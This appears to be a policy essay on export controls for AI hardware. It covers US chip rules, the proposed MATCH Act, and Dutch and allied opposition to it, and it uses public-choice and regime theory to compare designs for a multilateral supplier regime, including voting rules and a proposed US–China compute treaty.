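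The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

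None of the five countries belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Singapore and Malaysia both use its control list, and Singapore also joined the restrictions on Russia. These steps did little to reassure Washington about chips. The list's computer entry misses the newest AI servers, and the smuggling allegations of 2025 and 2026 concerned how officials and companies checked their customers more than what the law required. The Bureau can also change its view of a country quickly. It eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, although buyers there had helped supply Russia.

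The rule also warns governments that the Commerce Department will monitor which countries tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system or sanctions on the companies involved. The Battle Act of 1951 worked similarly, but put aid at risk instead of trade. The United States alone decides what counts as tolerating evasion, and a country that disagrees can only try to negotiate.

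The threat may work on small trading countries, which need American chips and customers. But it gives their governments little reason to report problems. Officials in Kuala Lumpur who uncover a large smuggling network might show that their controls work, but might also supply the evidence for a penalty. The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress with support from both parties would further tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The American Institute of Physics lists it as the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. It was introduced in the House on 2 April and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and write restrictions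 on five Chinese chip companies into law. At present, any administration can loosen the controls without Congress's approval.

The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not make enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their equipment, unless a national security waiver gave them more time. This would in effect end the current arrangement, in which the United States exempts Dutch and Japanese equipment and relies on those countries' own laws.

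The MATCH Act's largest change would be to servicing. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Their engineers work in the factories full time, calibrating machines and replacing worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers.

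ChinaTalk itself is less sure, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories or with local contractors. Parts are a bigger problem, but Chinese firms can supply some, possibly including the lasers that provide light for lithography machines. China's own etching and deposition tools are close to what advanced chips require, but its lithography machines are not, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how long Chinese factories could keep their ASML machines running.

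The sponsors also appeal to fairness. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts complained that American controls are stronger than those of close allies and that China uses front companies to evade restrictions on individual firms. A countrywide ban would remove the need to identify the front companies. But it would also cover Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so it is harder to defend as a narrow security measure.

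ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025. The proposed MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. China has already encouraged this by telling its chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. But Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS.

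By early December 2026, the MATCH Act's supporters in Congress were trying to add it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holidays, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that allies should settle export controls through discussion. A senior European official said the White House, when asked about the bill, called it an initiative of Congress.

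The Dutch government is openly campaigning against the MATCH Act. During a visit to Beijing in November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said, "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect," according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had since announced a direct appeal to Congress.

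At the same time, the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Digital Pakistan reports that the Dutch trade minister signed during a visit to Washington and hoped to convince Congress that the existing Dutch restrictions were enough. Pax Silica aims more to secure supplies than to restrict exports. It includes some of the governments that an export control regime would need, but it is not such a regime, in which members would agree on a common control list and tell each other which licences they had refused.

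### What allies could refuse

The Netherlands could order ASML to ignore an American ban. European governments told their companies to ignore one in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies, including American firms' European subsidiaries, from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The United States dropped the sanctions a few months later.

ASML would be in a weaker position than the pipeline companies. Its machines use American components, including light sources from its California subsidiary Cymer. The United States could threaten supplies for all of ASML's machines, while the Chinese sales at stake are perhaps a fifth to a quarter of its revenue. ASML would probably comply with the American ban whatever its government said. European leaders also saw the pipeline as important to their energy security. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act instead threatens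 the profits of particular firms, which their governments may be less willing to defend.

The allies could stop the AI industry, but they cannot easily use that power to win an argument about export controls. American chip factories need ASML's machines to make the most advanced chips, and Nvidia depends on TSMC and on South Korean memory. However, a Dutch ban on exports to the United States would hurt ASML more than the MATCH Act would, and Taiwan is unlikely to threaten the country it relies on for defence.

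The United States needs other governments to inspect shipments, question local companies and share what they find, and those governments could plausibly withhold that cooperation. The Netherlands and Japan have so far let the United States use its foreign direct product rule against the smuggling of banned tools through other countries, according to ChinaTalk. They could withdraw that support or refuse to adopt the next American control. American officials would then have to enforce their rules in countries where they have no police powers.

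The Bureau would struggle to fill the gap. CSIS reports that many staff have left, including specialists who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies. If Congress gave allies 150 days to agree on technical controls, the United States might lack the people to negotiate them. The deadline could then lead to unilateral controls even if the Dutch and Japanese governments were willing to compromise.

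### What allies could enforce alone

If the United States abandoned its controls, the Netherlands and Japan could still keep the most important chipmaking machines from China. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports under Dutch and EU law, Japan controls those of Nikon and Canon, and neither needs American consent to refuse a licence. China is weakest at lithography, the step these machines perform, so the two governments could probably slow its progress considerably on their own.

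They would have much less control over other tools. Japan could restrict Tokyo Electron, but Applied Materials and Lam Research could then take its Chinese customers. American toolmakers earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so they would have a lot to gain. Japanese and Dutch firms would ask why they should lose sales to protect a policy the Americans had given up. CNAS says more generally that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market.

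The allies could do even less about finished chips. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 for a Chinese customer first goes to the United States for testing, so Taiwan could not stop it by refusing to license direct shipments from TSMC to China. Taiwan would have to block exports to the United States, its main protector, or demand a promise that American customers would not re-export the chips. South Korea would face the same difficulty with the memory in these chips. Britain and the EU also control some AI chips, but most of them never pass through Europe.

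Supplier states could therefore maintain a control on lithography without the United States, but a control on American-designed AI chips would end if the United States withdrew. The MATCH Act would reduce one part of the risk, because a later president could not remove the equipment controls alone. It would give Congress more power over the policy but still give allied governments no say.

### China as a supplier

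China is the main target of these controls, but it also makes AI chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, Huawei was reported to be producing 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. The foundation supports the bill, but the figure is a useful rough guide. Huawei has announced that the chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. The year's production would equal roughly 380,000 H100s, less than Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2025.

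The Foundation for American Innovation describes China's effort to build its own chip industry as serious but still far behind the frontier. Buyers in China still pay smugglers for Nvidia chips, so Chinese firms probably have few of their own chips to spare for export.

Foreign availability is low for now, which is when supplier states' controls work best. If Huawei's production grows faster than Chinese demand, a country such as Malaysia could respond to American licence requirements by buying Chinese chips. Those chips would be slower, but the seller would not ask who rented them.

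China already has more power as a supplier of raw materials. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips, and refines most rare earths, which manufacturers use in the magnets of precision motors. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a much wider control that would have covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, adopting the logic of the foreign direct product rule. It suspended this control in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States.

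In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in new regulations on supply-chain security. CSIS expects China to use them if the MATCH Act becomes law, and thinks European firms would suffer along with American ones. The Netherlands is especially exposed because its manufacturers need Chinese materials and EU members still issue their own export licences. China could therefore punish the Dutch for refusing an export licence without punishing their neighbours.

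In 2025, partly because of American pressure over the affiliates rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting chip shortage shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

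## Designing a supplier regime for AI hardware without a dominant power

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He was objecting to the MATCH Act, which threatens to extend American controls to allied equipment. Supplier states could instead write the rules together, with no single government able to impose them. Whether that could work depends on how many members must agree to a decision and whether states will follow rules that no dominant power enforces.

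### The price of everyone's consent

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what it will vote on. Every rule has two costs. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that go against it. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements that never happen. They rise as more members have to agree. If Nₐ is the number who must agree, the best rule minimises the sum of the two:

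Total cost = external costs(Nₐ) + decision costs(Nₐ)

Reaching a decision becomes much harder as the voting rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs 30 of 42 votes and one member asks too much for its support, the sponsors can turn to another. If it needs all 42, they can't replace any member's vote, so every member can hold out for concessions.

Relaxing unanimity slightly removes much of this power. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where 20% of the property owners in an area could stop a zoning change. A stubborn owner needed allies to block a change, so he had less reason to hold out for a payment. Buchanan and Tullock still argue, in *The Rule of Unanimity*, that unanimity would always be the best rule if bargaining took almost no time or effort.

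Their theory also explains why a government might insist on a veto. A member that could suffer severe damage may prefer no collective action to a rule that lets others override it. ASML earns a large share of its revenue in China, so the Netherlands has good reason to want a veto over lithography controls. It has much less reason to want one over AI chips. Groups with very different members are in the worst position, because unanimity is hardest for them to reach and they trust each other too little to give it up. Buchanan and Tullock advise such groups to decide fewer things together.

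The theory fits states less well than towns. A property owner cannot easily leave town or ignore a zoning decision, but a government can leave a regime, and no court will make it apply a control it voted against. Losing a vote therefore harms a state less than it harms a property owner. A failed vote also does less harm than it would in a town, because willing governments can act without the group, as they did with quantum computers.

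### Cooperation after a hegemon

A hegemon is a state powerful enough to make and enforce the rules. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that hegemons often help to create regimes but argued that states can cooperate without one. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state helps the others just by pursuing its own interests. Cooperation starts from a conflict, which governments have to adjust their policies to resolve. Export controls need cooperation in this sense, because each toolmaking country gains by selling to China while the others stay out of that market.

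Keohane's conditions are fairly demanding. Governments must see a common or complementary interest. They must be few enough to monitor one another's compliance, and each must be able to punish a cheat. They must also expect to keep dealing with each other and care about what they would lose later.

Suppose two states make the same machine. If both refuse to sell it to a risky buyer, each values the result at 3 a year, counting security as well as sales. If both sell, each gets 2. If only one sells, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In any single year, selling is the better choice whatever the other state does, although both would be better off if both refused.

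Over many years, whether a state gains by cheating depends on how quickly the other state notices. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until the other finds out and starts selling too, and then loses 1 a year permanently. If each government values next year's result at 80% of this year's and discovery takes three years, the years after discovery make up 0.8³, or 51%, of the value of the whole future, so cheating brings a small net loss. If discovery takes four years, the share falls to 0.8⁴, or 41%, and cheating brings a net gain. Faster inspections can therefore deter cheating even if the punishment stays the same.

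Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, challenged the assumption that only a hegemon will supply public goods, benefits that nobody can be excluded from. The theory holds only if smaller states cannot organise to supply these goods together, and Snidal thought they often could. His models show that a hegemon's decline can make states better off as a group and the distribution of gains fairer.

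Suppose each supplier that restrains its exports loses 10 and gives every supplier, including itself, 3 in security. A supplier acting alone has a net loss of 7. If four act together, each loses 10 but gains 12 in security, so they benefit even if everyone else keeps selling. If one of the four drops out, the remaining three each gain only 9, less than they lose, and will probably stop too. This gives all four a reason to stay.

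Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to keep than to create, and that new ones usually grow out of old ones. Van Ham (1992) reports in *The lack of a Big Bully* that Snidal criticized the idea that regimes outlast a hegemon through inertia as an ad hoc addition to the theory. The Wassenaar Arrangement has lasted, but it places few burdens on its members, so its survival is weak evidence that a stricter regime would last.

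### How well AI hardware fits

AI hardware meets the condition on numbers because, outside China, firms from only six places lead nearly every step of production: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. All but Taiwan already belong to the Arrangement, and Taiwan follows much of its control list.

Lithography machines are easy to monitor because they are huge, ASML sells only a few hundred a year, and its engineers visit them repeatedly. Chips are much harder to monitor, and smugglers have moved very large numbers of them to China.

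AI hardware also has small groups of suppliers like those Snidal describes, but no member can be replaced. In the example, any four suppliers would do, whereas a control on AI hardware achieves little until everyone who makes a comparable product applies it. The Netherlands and Japan may be enough for lithography, and the United States and Japan are the minimum for etching tools. Each member therefore has a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule.

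The suppliers' shared interests are weaker. All six restrict exports to Russia, but they disagree about how far to restrict exports to China. Even within the United States, the administration has been loosening controls on chips while Congress tries to tighten controls on equipment. The condition on punishment is the hardest to meet, because the allies can hardly hurt the United States without hurting themselves more.

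In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled arguing that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. It still has much of that ability over AI hardware, so a supplier regime would need the United States to accept limits on itself. In return, it would get things it cannot easily get through its own law, such as inspections on foreign soil and allied controls that survive a change of government. Keohane also warned that a state can join a regime voluntarily and still have had little choice. If the allies joined a supplier regime to escape the MATCH Act, the United States would set most of its terms.

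### Voting rules compared

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 42 members has a 98% chance of accepting any proposal, independently of the others. Even in a group this agreeable, a proposal has a 43% chance of reaching consensus (0.98⁴²). If one member turns hostile and accepts only 10% of proposals, the chance falls to 4% (0.98⁴¹ × 0.1).

If the group can override a single objection, it succeeds 47% of the time. Nobody objects in 4% of cases, only the hostile member objects in 39%, and only one of the other members objects in another 4%.

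A double majority requires support from enough members, who must together account for enough of the supply. In the table, this means 34 of the 42 members, including all five that are essential suppliers of AI hardware. The last row instead assumes a separate group of six essential suppliers, made up of those five and Taiwan.

| Rule | Every member at 98% | One non-supplier at 10% | One essential supplier at 10% |
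|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of 42 | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Consensus, overriding one objection | 79% | 47% | 47% |
| Consensus, overriding two objections | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Double majority | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Consensus of six essential suppliers | 89% | 89% (not a member) | 9% |

A small group and double-majority voting both solve the problem of a hostile state that makes none of the hardware, such as Russia, but double-majority voting does so without anyone having to leave. Neither helps much if an essential supplier turns hostile.

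Members could also weight votes by each state's share of the supply of an item and require, say, 80% of the weight to adopt a control. Any state with more than 20% could then block a control alone. The EU's Council, whose laws normally need the support of 55% of governments representing 65% of the population, prevents this by requiring at least four governments to object before a law can be blocked on population grounds. A similar rule would let the other suppliers outvote the Netherlands on lithography, but they would gain little, because a control on ASML's machines has no effect if the Dutch government will not apply it and nobody else can make ASML comply.

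Governments react to the same events and read the same texts, so their objections come in clusters and their votes are not independent. Suppose that half of all proposals are uncontroversial, with each member 99.9% likely to accept them, and half are disputed, with each member 96.1% likely to accept. Each member's average chance of accepting is still 98%, but consensus now succeeds 57% of the time instead of 43%. Members agree on 96% of the uncontroversial proposals but only 19% of the disputed ones, and a proposal on AI chips would surely be disputed.

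Bargaining also changes the odds. Sponsors rewrite proposals to win over doubters and withdraw proposals that have no chance of passing, which makes consensus look more successful. But a member with no real objection may threaten a veto to win concessions, which it would have less reason to do if the others could override it. The table also leaves out what happens after the vote, when a member on the losing side may refuse to apply the control.

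### From founding members to exit

*Founding members.* Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge a group as long as the harm from leaving someone out exceeds the added difficulty of making decisions with them. That test would admit Taiwan to a regime for AI hardware but not Russia. Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, so the other members could admit it without recognising it as a state, though China would protest. Malaysia and Singapore matter more as transit points than as suppliers of advanced chips. They could become associates that share licence refusals and accept inspections but do not vote on the control list, and they would want easier access to chips in return.

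The obvious way to define controlled items would be to use TPP, the American measure of AI chip speed, for chips and physical limits such as wavelength for lithography. Chip thresholds would need an update every year. A technical panel could propose each update, which could take effect after 60 days unless two members objected. Under the Arrangement's validity notes, by contrast, one member can end a control by withholding its consent. The panel should also check which listed items suppliers outside the regime can now provide and propose dropping them, since controlling those items costs members sales for no benefit.

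Members need more protection when the regime adds a new kind of item than when it updates an existing control. A workable decision rule for new items would require the consent of every member that makes the item, and of at least four of the six members in total. South Korea, which does not make lithography machines, could not by itself block a control on them. If each member is 98% likely to accept a lithography proposal, it would pass about 96% of the time, because only the Dutch and Japanese votes are essential.

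A member that loses a vote could opt out of the control if it gave its reasons by a deadline. An opt-out does little harm if the member does not make the item. For members that do make it, the regime could provide that a control takes effect only when states with 90% of the supply have put it into law. No government would then have to give up sales before its competitors did.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had such a condition. It could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not start without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. A starting condition protects the first mover, but it also gives a veto to any state needed to meet it.

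COCOM let any member block a sensitive sale, while Wassenaar's members only tell each other when they approve a sale that another member has refused, often after the goods have left. A regime for AI hardware could delay such sales instead. Once one member had refused a buyer, no other could approve an essentially identical sale for 60 days while the members consulted. After that, approval would need a majority's consent.

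A government could abuse binding refusals by refusing a sale that its own firm was about to lose, just to stop a foreign rival from winning it. The refusing state should therefore have to show its evidence, and the refusal should lapse after a year. The United States would probably resist binding refusals most, because allies could use them to hold Washington to a policy it wanted to relax.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American chip controls rely on abilities they do not provide. Officials would have to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power or combining slower chips. Inspectors from several member countries could do some of this work. If these inspectors also held the shipping records and location data, allies would not have to rely on American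 accounts of where the chips are.

Researchers have already proposed many of the tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, drawing on work about location checks, on-chip controls and other methods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is getting states and firms to adopt such checks, not building them. It suggests paying for pilot projects in public health systems, farm advice and education, where the political risk is lowest. Chipmakers might prefer one common standard to several national ones.

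Members would have to settle the rules for suspension and exit before admitting anyone. A state facing suspension should have no vote on it, and once suspended it should stop receiving refusal notices and inspection data. In a group of six, a reasonable threshold for suspension would be four of the other five members. Requiring all five would let one friend protect an offender, and requiring only three would let a narrow majority punish a member over a trade dispute. The rules could require a state that wants to leave to give a year's notice and keep applying the controls in the meantime, though nobody could force it to comply.

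### Agreements that would include China

All of these rules assume that suppliers are restricting someone else, but some published proposals would restrict the members too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to stop its development until it is safe.

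The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at about 760 H100s. Export controls would block sales of chips and the inputs for making them to countries that did not join.

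An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues kept it small so that few governments would have to agree to a change, the same reasoning as Buchanan and Tullock's argument about decision costs. Because the two powers would not trust each other, each could also verify compliance independently.

The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections could expose secrets. It offers a staged path towards the treaty. The proposal is more useful here as a benchmark, because it shows how intrusive an agreement between rivals would have to be.

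SIPRI's proposal for involving China is much more modest. It would keep the existing regimes and review China's stalled membership applications. China already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a government white paper from late 2025 stressed its active role there. SIPRI hopes that small steps towards membership would encourage China to bring its controls closer to the common lists, though it calls this "highly challenging" at present. It sees Australia, the EU and other middle powers as the natural defenders of the regimes, since many of them depend on both China and the United States. At a Canberra workshop in September 2026, Australian officials, researchers and firms discussed what such states could do (SIPRI, 2026).

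### The complaint from buyers

China has also challenged supplier groups from outside. It submitted resolutions on the peaceful use of technology to the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and support grew from 78 votes to 94 and then 105, according to SIPRI (2024). In all three, China complained that national controls and the regimes place "undue" restrictions on trade for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it criticised the restrictions more harshly, describing them as increasing, but softened its demand that the regimes be open to all states, asking only that they be "transparent and inclusive".

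The votes did not split by membership in the Arrangement. Russia and South Africa, both members, supported all three resolutions, while India and Mexico abstained. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024, as it was finishing its terms as chair of the nuclear and missile regimes. Argentina switched from abstaining to voting against.

Some Western governments saw the campaign as China's answer to American chip controls. SIPRI thinks the campaign also drew on older grievances among developing countries, including some about sanctions rather than export control regimes. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons recognise a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes, although none obliges a state to supply anything. No such treaty covers AI hardware, so a country that cannot get chips has no treaty right to cite, and suppliers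 have no agreed ban to justify a refusal.

Western governments reply that every country can use the regimes' lists and guidelines, and that countries with export controls tend to trade more in high technology. The second point is weak because rich countries with large technology sectors are also more likely to have such controls. The complaint fits Keohane's warning that a regime can serve its members well and still harm everyone else, as a cartel does.

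By late 2024, SIPRI had seen few if any signs that the resolutions had affected the regimes' work. The greater danger is that countries outside the regimes will stop copying their control lists. A group of six rich suppliers would be especially exposed to this danger, because it would need help from transit countries it had shut out of its decisions. The group could guarantee licences for hospitals and universities up to a fixed amount of computing power, publish its refusal figures and let outsiders comment on draft thresholds. The guarantee would need inspections, since Chinese universities are among the buyers of restricted chips.

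### Three designs under strain

The table compares three designs. The broad regime keeps Wassenaar's consensus rule and admits every supplier willing to join. The small group consists of the six essential suppliers and follows the rules on voting, refusals and suspension described above. The treaty is the one Scher and colleagues propose.

| Event | Broad regime | Small group | Treaty with China |
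|---|---|---|---|
| A member turns hostile | It can block every new control and keeps receiving information | The others can suspend it but lose control of what it makes | Either power can paralyse the Council |
| The United States relaxes | The others can keep their own controls | Controls on lithography can survive; those on American chips probably cannot | China may welcome it, if inspections continue |
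| The United States overreaches | The others can only protest | They can withhold inspections and information | China can threaten to leave |
| An outside supplier catches up | It can join, with a veto | The control loses its effect | China is already inside; both powers can press newcomers |

The small group copes best with a hostile member. Suspending that member would protect the group's secrets and votes, but if it were the Netherlands, the group would still lose most of its control over lithography. CSIS cites the regime theorist Arthur Stein's view that a regime lasts only as long as the interests behind it, which is a problem for a group that cannot replace any of its members. The broad regime copes worst, but its members can still adopt a blocked control nationally. A breakdown of the treaty would be the most dangerous, because China might by then have imported large numbers of advanced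 chips under its terms, though inspections would give some warning.

None of the designs can force the United States to keep a control. The small group could come closest if Washington accepted binding refusals. Washington might accept them, and promise not to apply its own rules to members that complied, if allies tightened their controls on equipment and its servicing, as the MATCH Act's supporters want. Each side would get something it cannot easily get alone. A later president could still break the promise, but the United States would then lose the inspections and allied controls that came with it.

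If the United States overreached instead, the allies would do better to respond together. The Dutch are already trying this through the EU. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, planned to raise the US chip curbs bill with the other trade ministers, and ten members of the Dutch parliament proposed a motion asking the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial parts. His government argues that the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). But the EU does not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so it cannot represent most of the suppliers.

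Supporters of American leadership doubt that a group of equals would act at all. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting the equipment its military ambitions depend on. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 partly support this view, since they followed American pressure. Without a leader, six governments could easily settle for whatever the most reluctant one would accept. However, the argument assumes a leader with a steady policy, and American rules on chips have changed direction several times since 2022.

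The last event, an outside supplier catching up, may only be a matter of time. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) writes that China's new immersion lithography machines are not yet ready for production, but that servicing by American and allied firms is speeding up their development. Chiu thinks existing American rules allow a response. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) is more pessimistic about controls in general. He thinks they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

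Once Chinese firms could supply comparable machines, the small group would give up sales for little security. The broad regime could invite China to join, but it would then need consensus among members that included two likely objectors. If both accepted only 10% of proposals and the other 40 members each accepted 98%, fewer than one proposal in 200 would pass. A treaty is the only one of the three designs that could still limit China's AI hardware at that point, but China would have less reason to sign one, because the suppliers have the most to offer while it still needs their machines.
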